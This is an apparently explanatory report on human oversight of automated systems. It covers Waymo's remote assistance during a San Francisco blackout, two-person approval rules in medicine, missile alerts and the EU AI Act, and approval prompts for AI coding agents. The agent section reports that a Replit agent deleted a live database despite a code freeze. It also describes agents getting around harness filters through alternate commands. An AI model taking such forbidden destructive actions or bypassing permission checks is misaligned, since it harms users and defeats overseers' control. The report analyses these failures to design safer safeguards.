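Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, shows how far simultaneous requests for help can exceed the capacity of a workforce sized for average demand. If every car in the US drove itself, asked for help once in 397 hours and needed five minutes each time, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 cars are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If they all needed help at once, clearing the requests would take about 40 minutes, even with every operator in the country on duty and helping only Boston. The request rate is based on disengagements of Waymo's test cars in 2018, so the national total is out of date, but simultaneous requests would still overwhelm the operators at any plausible rate.

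A company can also limit demand. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This works best early, because the queue keeps growing. In the example with 25 requests a minute, the queue has 50 cars after 10 minutes and 275 after 55.

The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith points out that some robotaxis block others, so clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first. A system that treats every car as independent would not account for this. Smith also warns that handling excess requests poorly can make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

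### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that the cars wait until someone answers. They often wait in or near an intersection.

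By Waymo's account, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to their depots.

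Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. The stoppages averaged nearly two for each car in the area, so fewer cars stalled than the more than 1,500 that some later accounts describe.

The city's account focuses on the effects on emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments, reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, and one took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

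| Time | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | City |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants surge | Waymo |
| 5:28 p.m. | Staff call the hotline about an ambulance stuck behind a disabled Waymo car; it arrives 40 minutes late | City |
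| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers report a Waymo car blocking a fire crew on its way to another fire; one is still on hold ten minutes later | City |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | City |

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The first obstruction, at 2:20 p.m., came well before the surge in requests, so the backlog doesn't explain all of the obstructions.

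Neither side could say exactly how much harm the waiting cars caused. Waymo says not all 1,593 stoppages involved dark signals. Some may have resulted from congestion, erratic drivers or routine traffic, and in some cases only an expert review could show whether the car needed help. The city says it is hard to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the power failure, and that most of the additional emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars. It also believes its own count is too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of recording incidents.

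The 96 percent figure, which measures how the stoppages ended, also leaves out how long they lasted, so a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that blocked a street for forty. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The city still had no access to the duration or location of each stop when it filed its comments in February.

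Requests came in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike", and a rough calculation suggests how misleading an average would have been. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, that would be about 20 crossings a minute. Seventy assistants taking 30 seconds per request could answer 140 requests a minute, so they could easily have handled that average rate even if every crossing had led to a request. However, many requests may have taken longer than 30 seconds, and the figure of 70 assistants dates from two months later and covers every city and every kind of request.

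The hotline failure looks more like a problem of priorities. Five minutes of work on each of the 31 calls would have kept one person busy for about half of those five hours. Two or three people assigned only to the hotline could probably have answered most calls promptly, though someone would still have had to move the cars. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests had caused both the hotline delays and the slow answers to its cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a company representative as saying that Waymo "did not perform well".

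### Asking less often

Waymo's main remedy was to change when its cars request confirmation. It had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests about dark traffic signals. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests so that it can respond sooner, and told the city it had created a triage system and given hotline staff more training.

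This addresses the queue more directly than hiring does. In the example with ten assistants, reducing requests from 25 to 16 a minute stops the queue from growing indefinitely and brings the average wait to 6 seconds. But the cars then cross more dark signals without a person checking. If the software misjudges some kind of intersection, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can handle dark signals, but Waymo has not said how many of them followed a remote assistant's confirmation.

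A blackout setting also doesn't cover other emergencies. An earthquake could close roads, damage the mobile network and bring thousands of people onto the streets. The cars would then send different requests, or have no connection to send them. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them.

### Rules for remote assistance

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the rules distinguish a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal. Both need training and a driver's license, and must be able to immobilize the car and follow first responders' instructions.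 Only remote drivers need a dedicated permit, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A foreign license is enough, so Waymo can continue to use its assistants in the Philippines, who are about half of the total. Markey's office objects that a foreign license doesn't show knowledge of US road rules. Waymo replies that it trains these assistants in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a US team.

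Since July 1, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the situation of the car involved. This rule would have applied to the 53-minute call. The Assembly's summary lists no similar limit on how long a car may wait for an assistant, and no maximum number of cars per assistant. A fixed ratio would be crude, since a fleet that rarely needs help requires fewer assistants. A better response to the San Francisco problem would be to require companies to show how their systems cope when a large share of the fleet needs help at once.

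The new reporting rules would also leave out much of what happened there. Companies must report an "immobilization" when a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. This definition would exclude the 96 percent of stoppages that ended with the car driving on, however long they lasted. The utilities regulator's two-minute measure includes them.

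There are no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey has called for federal oversight, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven companies refused to tell him how often their vehicles get help. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most of them on their own. That is a fair point about driving ability, but outsiders need the number of requests and the handling times to judge whether a company has enough assistants.

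### California's freeway order

The April rules also let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict a company's operations without suspending its permit. On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other cities too, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Its cars still use ordinary streets in California.

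Neither the DMV nor Waymo has publicly attributed these events to remote staff. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the DMV said it acted because the cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, despite restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May. There is no public information on whether any of the cars sent a request for help or received advice in November.

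In the earlier incidents, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones six times in the Phoenix area in April, and seven cars did so near San Francisco on May 18, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In the resulting recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

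These failures are nearly the opposite of the one in San Francisco. At the dark signals, the cars detected a problem and sent requests faster than people could answer them. A car that doesn't detect a construction zone sends no request about it, so adding remote assistants who only answer requests would not help. Waymo updated the software on its driverless cars by June 29. According to NHTSA, it also made operational changes to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote assistants do more if a car enters one. The November incidents happened after those changes.

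## Requiring a second person to confirm

A driverless car that asks for help needs an answer from only one remote assistant, but organizations require two people to agree on some actions. Two US missile officers must turn their launch keys at the same time, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both. In many hospitals, two nurses must check certain drugs before a patient receives them.

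These rules guard against different dangers. The second launch key mainly stops a rogue officer. Both officers act on the same order, so the second key gives little protection if the order is wrong. The second nurse is there to catch an honest mistake, which requires noticing something a competent colleague has just missed.

Like the two-out-of-two sensor voting described earlier, a rule that needs two approvals makes wrong releases rarer but wrong refusals more common.

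### Why the probabilities don't multiply

Suppose each of two people wrongly approves a dangerous request one time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, meaning the second person is no more likely to err when the first has erred, both will approve it one time in 10,000. Their mistakes are often not independent, because the two people may have the same training, look at the same screen and be equally tired. The second person may also know that the first has already approved.

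A US handbook on human reliability by Swain and Guttmann (1983) gives formulas for this as part of its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In the formulas, *P* is the second person's chance of error when working independently.

| Dependence | Second person's chance of error once the first has erred | If *P* = 1% | Both err, if the first also errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
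| Low | (1 + 19*P*)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *P*)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five equations have the form *d* + (1 − *d*)*P*. This can be read as the second person repeating the first person's error with probability *d*, and otherwise erring at the usual rate, *P*. The value of *d* is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high.

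With high dependence, a more accurate second checker hardly helps. Training that cuts the second person's error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 leaves the joint failure rate at about 1 in 200. Reducing the dependence from high to low makes joint failures more than eight times rarer. Adding a third approver who depends just as heavily on the second lowers the rate only to about 1 in 390, compared with 1 in a million for three independent people.

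The formulas are more precise than the evidence behind them. Swain and Guttmann did not document a basis for the values of *d* and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park have begun to estimate *d* from the errors of students who operated a simulated reactor during startup. In eight example pairs of actions, *d* ranged from 20 to 100 percent.

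These estimates are preliminary because each relies on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. Pairs that never failed together are missing from the examples, which probably makes dependence look stronger than it was. The study also measured one person's successive actions, and a colleague checking those actions may behave differently.

### Two people watching one machine

One might expect a second person to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students in a simple flight simulation, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. They followed a target, watched gauges and tracked their position on a map. A computer aid announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Over four flights, it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong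 instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If partners had erred independently, fewer than two of the wrong instructions would have been accepted by both partners, and an experiment of this size should have detected such a large improvement.

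The setup may have put the pairs at a disadvantage. The co-pilot also had to solve arithmetic problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up in time. Professional crews may also do better than students, although Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a related study of two-pilot crews. That study had no solo pilots for comparison.

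Skitka also found that telling students they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students whose training explained automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the two groups missed about the same number of unannounced events.

Adding a partner may not help, partly because people try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by Helene Cymek, reports two experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and some with a partner. Partners who expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, these partners found no more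 failures than one person alone.

Reduced effort might not be the whole explanation. If a person working alone finds 60 percent of failures, and each of two partners finds 25 percent fewer, or 45 percent, the pair should still find about 70 percent, provided their misses are independent. A 25 percent drop cancels the benefit of a partner only if someone working alone would find about 89 percent or more. Below that level, the partners must also have tended to miss the same failures.

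Partners who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams did find more failures. This is encouraging because an organization can give such feedback by recording and reviewing each person's checks separately.

People may also try less hard when the first checker is a machine. In a later study led by Cymek, 44 volunteers inspected electronic components for defects such as bad welds. Pinker writes in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* that one group worked alone and the other double-checked components that had already been inspected. The Psychologist reports that those who worked with a robot looked for defects less attentively, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. When automation proposes an action and two people must approve it, both may therefore be relying on the machine as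 well as on each other.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have required double-checks for decades with little evidence that they work. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found too little evidence to support or refute the practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and reached much the same conclusion. Only three were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

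Nurses rarely double-check doses independently. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an observational study of more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70 percent of the doses, but nurses did one for only about 1 percent of those. In 93 percent of cases they shared information as they checked, for example by naming the drug. These shared checks had no detectable effect on errors.

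When nurses at the same hospital chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, there were 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 without the check. Nurses may be good at judging when they need help, but those who ask for a check may also be more careful in other ways.

Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. But the error count came from staff reports, so it would leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

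These studies can't show whether a truly independent check would work. Westbrook and colleagues tested this directly in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses gave medicines in 41 two-hour simulations with planted medication errors. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order.

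| | Errors found by single-checking | Errors found by independent double-checking |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

If two nurses missed errors independently, each at the single-checking rate, together they would have found about 89 percent of them. Fitting the THERP formula to the overall result gives a *d* of about 49 percent, almost exactly THERP's level for high dependence. For experienced nurses, *d* is about 17 percent, close to the level for moderate dependence. These figures are rough because *d* here combines several effects. Some errors were probably hard for everyone to spot, and nurses also made less effort in pairs. Less experienced nurses found 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

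Less experienced nurses appeared to do slightly worse with double-checking than with single-checking, which even complete dependence between the two checks can't explain. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial provides no evidence that the second check helped them.

Independent double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said it was not feasible on busy wards. Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring it and let nurses decide when they need a second check. The argument is good for most drugs but weaker for the few where an error could kill, because experienced nurses missed about half as many errors with an independent check.

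An earlier trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found a benefit in a simulated emergency. Seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked caught a planted error, compared with two of 22 in the single-check group, but most of the double-checking pairs still missed it.

A second person can check the right item and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not recognize the error.

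A trial in which emergency doctors regularly presented their cases to a colleague for feedback had a better result, although the first doctor's opinion was not hidden. The trial covered 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, each of which worked with and without the cross-checks, according to AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments*. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018) report in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* that adverse events fell significantly, though mainly because there were fewer near misses. Explaining a case aloud may reveal gaps in the first doctor's reasoning, whereas reading out a drug's name gives the other nurse little to question.

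### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, a single employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

At 8:05 a.m., a supervisor began an unannounced drill by phoning the warning officers and pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command. The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing only that it was not a drill and believing that the attack was real.

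This officer chose the live alert from a menu of live and test messages. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes" at 8:07. The prompt was worded the same for tests and real alerts, and it did not repeat the message text.

A clearer prompt could have caught an officer who had picked the wrong item from the menu, but it would probably not have stopped one who believed a missile was coming and intended to warn the public. The FCC could not settle which had happened, because the officer refused to be interviewed. A second approval could have helped in either case. The other officers had heard the word "exercise" and knew it was a drill, so one of them would probably have refused to approve the alert.

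The agency could not easily undo the release. It canceled further transmission at 8:12, but this did not remove the message from people's phones. The agency had no correction ready and did not send one through the alert systems until 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alarm.

The agency now requires two credentialed warning officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. It also prepared a correction message, required that supervisors get advance notice of drills, and asked its software supplier to separate tests from live alerts more clearly. In its final report that April, the FCC recommended that more than one credentialed person check the content of any missile or other high-impact alert, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

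The new rule would delay the warning in a real attack. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so even a one-minute check would leave people less time to find shelter. If the second officer is absent or mistakenly refuses, the warning may not go out at all. The agency can reduce this risk by always having a third officer who can act as the second approver.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

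The European Union has written a two-person rule into law for one use of AI. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out the human oversight that "high-risk" AI systems must allow. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that such awareness reduces some errors but leaves many.

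The two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face that a street camera recorded. An organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check that people are who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveler's face with their passport photo.

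The requirement for two people does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the main uses of remote identification, so much of the rule's effect depends on how often governments use this exception.

The word "separately" also allows weak checks. The act's preamble allows the two people to include the person operating the system, and suggests that automatically logging their verifications could be enough. A log can show that two people clicked at different times, but not whether the second knew the first person's answer.

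Even two careful reviewers may make the same mistake, because the search returns the faces that look most like the one being searched for. Suppose each reviewer would confirm 20 percent of false matches. Two independent reviewers would both confirm 4 percent. With high dependence between them, they would both confirm 12 percent, so the second reviewer would remove fewer than half of the first one's errors.

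The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone the requirements for this group of high-risk systems until December 2, 2027.

### What makes a second check independent

The second person needs information that did not come from the first. A second nurse can calculate a child's dose from the prescription and the child's weight instead of checking a colleague's arithmetic. An officer who receives a missile warning can call Pacific Command on a known number while another prepares the alert. Someone reviewing a face match can look for evidence of where the person was that day, which doesn't depend on how similar the two faces are.

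The second person should also answer before seeing the first answer, as the second radiologist does in some breast-screening programs. Software can enforce this by hiding each response until both are in. It should not let the second person copy the first entry, the way the Therac-25 let operators copy treatment data by pressing the return key. If the answers differ, the two people can discuss the case, which keeps the benefit the emergency doctors seem to have gained from talking.

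An organization can measure dependence between reviewers by planting known errors. Suppose reviewers miss 10 percent of the errors when working alone, but 55 percent of those a colleague has already approved. Rearranging the THERP formula gives *d* = (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 50 percent. If hiding the colleague's answer brings the 55 percent miss rate close to 10 percent, deference was the main problem. If the rate stays high, both reviewers are probably missing the same things, and they need different evidence.

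The second person must be free to refuse. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. It also lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks. A reviewer in a hurry has less chance to find a reason to refuse. The action must also wait for the answer. On TransAsia 235, the second pilot asked for a cross-check, but the other pilot had already moved the engine lever. A system that holds the action until both people have answered would prevent this, provided it can wait in a safe state and the second person can refuse without the first person's permission.

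## Approval prompts for AI agents

The two-person rules described so far mostly apply to occasional actions. An AI agent that writes software may ask one person for approval dozens of times during a single task. People who receive that many requests tend to approve them without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue.

### How software holds an agent's command

An agent combines a language model with a program called a harness. The model can't run anything itself. It produces text that names a tool and an input, such as a command to delete a folder, and the harness decides whether to carry it out. A typical coding agent works like this:

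1. The model proposes a command.
2. The harness compares the command with its deny rules and refuses any match.
3. It compares the command with its allow rules and runs any match at once. The built-in allow rules mostly cover actions that change nothing, such as searching files.
4. It shows the remaining commands to the user, who can approve, refuse, or choose "don't ask again", which adds an allow rule.
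5. It returns the result or the refusal to the model, which proposes its next command.

The prompt in step 4 is a hold by consent. It usually has no time limit, so if the user is away, the agent waits.

If the wait may last hours, the software has to save its state so that it can resume later. Sill's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a service that processes agents' purchases, describes one way to do this. Sill stores the order it has checked, gives the agent a reference number, and puts the order in a reviewer's queue. If the reviewer approves, the stored order continues through the same steps as any other. If the reviewer refuses or the time runs out, Sill records the outcome and doesn't charge the customer. Because Sill stores the order, the reviewer's approval can't apply to a different order the agent proposes later.

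In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask users to approve actions as the agent works. Sixteen let users limit which files or services the agent can reach, and 14 accept written rules.

### Why an instruction to wait is not enough

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose software builds applications from written descriptions. He had declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Replit later recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de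 datos*.

Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze, it answered yes. That answer is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible confession as easily as a plausible excuse. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during development work. The agent could therefore delete the database despite being instructed to wait. If its login had given it read-only access to live data, any attempt to delete the database would have failed.

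*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them do so. In 56 of the reports, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction. In 28 cases, the harness had removed the instruction from the model's working text when it shortened the record of a long session, a problem that a model better at following instructions would not solve.

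Rules outside the model can also fail if they apply to the wording of a command instead of its effect. A harness that blocks the usual delete command, `rm`, may still let the agent delete the same file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports of filters with this kind of weakness. In another 77, the agent could use shell commands to get around a restriction on the harness's own file tools, for example to read a file that the harness had just blocked it from opening. Attaching the rule to the file, database or account is safer, because the rule then applies to every command that would access that resource. The agent also must not be able to edit the rules.

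### A draft standard for the pending state

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a formal protocol for holding an agent's actions. Under HEM, a component outside the agent puts the session into a state called HEM_PENDING. The trigger can be a written policy, a reading that crosses a limit, an exhausted budget, or the agent's declaration that it is unsure.

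While the session is pending, the component rejects every action that would change anything, including actions the policy normally allows. The agent can still read data and plan. This is stricter than holding a single command, and it stops the agent from reaching the same result by another route while the person decides. But it also stops unrelated work, and an attacker who can trigger holds can freeze the system. The draft therefore requires a limit on the rate of help requests from each session.

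The person can approve the action, approve it with conditions, redirect the agent to a different action, end the session, or ask for more time. If the budget has run out, the person can also pay for more. Approval does not override the policy, because the component rechecks the rules before it releases the action, much as a substation controller rechecks its interlocks before moving a breaker.

Each person has at least 60 seconds to answer. The operator chooses in advance what happens if they don't: the request passes to the next person, the work stays suspended, the session ends, or the action goes ahead. The action cannot go ahead without an answer if the operator has classed it as high-value or a policy rule required the hold. If nobody on the list answers, the system must suspend the work or end the session. With three people and five minutes each, an unanswered request could stay open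 for about 16 minutes, since the system has up to 30 seconds to notify each new person.

HEM also tests for approval fatigue by giving the reviewer a score from 0 to 1. The score is based on how fast and how varied the answers are, how often the reviewer gives written reasons when the system recommends it, how long the session has lasted, and signs of emotional strain. If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in a row that each took less than 10 seconds, the reviewer can't approve anything for the next 30 minutes by default.

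The default weights make this test easy to defeat. Suppose a reviewer approves ten requests in a row in under three seconds each, early in a session and with no signs of strain. Without written reasons, the score is 0.35 and the rest period begins. If the reviewer pastes the same word into the reason box each time, the score rises to 0.55 and the approvals continue, because the draft does not allow the software to assess the quality of the reasons.

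HEM is one person's proposal, not a standard. Tom Sato, of the Japanese company MyAuberge K.K., submitted the first version on May 10, 2026, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft. In June the IETF's tracker listed the fifth version as an individual document, with no group responsible for it and no status as a planned standard. The version of September 5 expires on March 5, 2027. The text is still unsettled, since a recent revision had to restore several sections missing from the previous one.

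### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

On August 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking many users to approve individual commands. The change took effect a week later for new sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, takes the user's place in step 4. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the harness still lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. The classifier reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes elsewhere on the computer. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This makes it less likely to approve a dangerous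 command because of the agent's arguments or an attacker's text on a web page.

When the classifier blocks a command, the harness gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness asks the user to decide, or ends the run if no user is present.

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

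| | Testers | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the dangerous command | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Blocked it when the other did not | 6 | 800 |
| Block rate early in a session | About 17% | Stayed the same throughout |
| Block rate after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | Stayed the same throughout |

If the tester and the classifier had each been able to veto a command, together they would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. The testers would have added less than one percentage point to the classifier's own rate. They caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. The second figure rests on just six catches, but it suggests that people and the classifier may find the same commands hard to judge, much like the paired human checkers in the previous section.

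Anthropic also reports that, in real use, people approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all the prompts, because most commands are harmless, so the 97 percent doesn't by itself show carelessness. The rejected plans show that the same users do push back on some requests, though their reason may be that they want a different design, not that they see a danger.

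### Limits of the study

Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The company tested its own product and has a commercial interest in the result.

The artificial environment could have affected the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer with a live database to protect might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more alert than a developer doing routine work.

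Differences between the people tested could also explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who approved quickly from the start.

The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch. Anthropic's earlier test used 52 real actions that its employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, though with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

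Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. It covered only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

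The grading model may have made mistakes. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, harmful sessions would have been more common in auto mode overall. Anthropic does not give the two flagging rates.

Even with these limits, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that ordinary prompts look like a poor defense against obvious dangers. If real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

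Anthropic nevertheless recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems customers depend on. This advice is reasonable if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system and has time to check the change. The study did not test that kind of review, so it can't show how much an expert would catch.

### Uninformative prompts and tired reviewers

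A person can read every prompt carefully and still approve something harmful. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, approving the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense shell script and an option to skip future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that can also edit many other files.

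In 80 reports, including at least six of those 31, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. These counts don't measure how often such failures happen, because people are more likely to report dramatic losses than near misses. An AI agent also did much of the labeling, although the researchers reviewed its work.

Anthropic's testers had a different problem because the danger was visible in the text of the command, so that study mainly measures attention. It probably overstates how well people would do with a command like `python3 setup.py`, where the prompt contains no warning.

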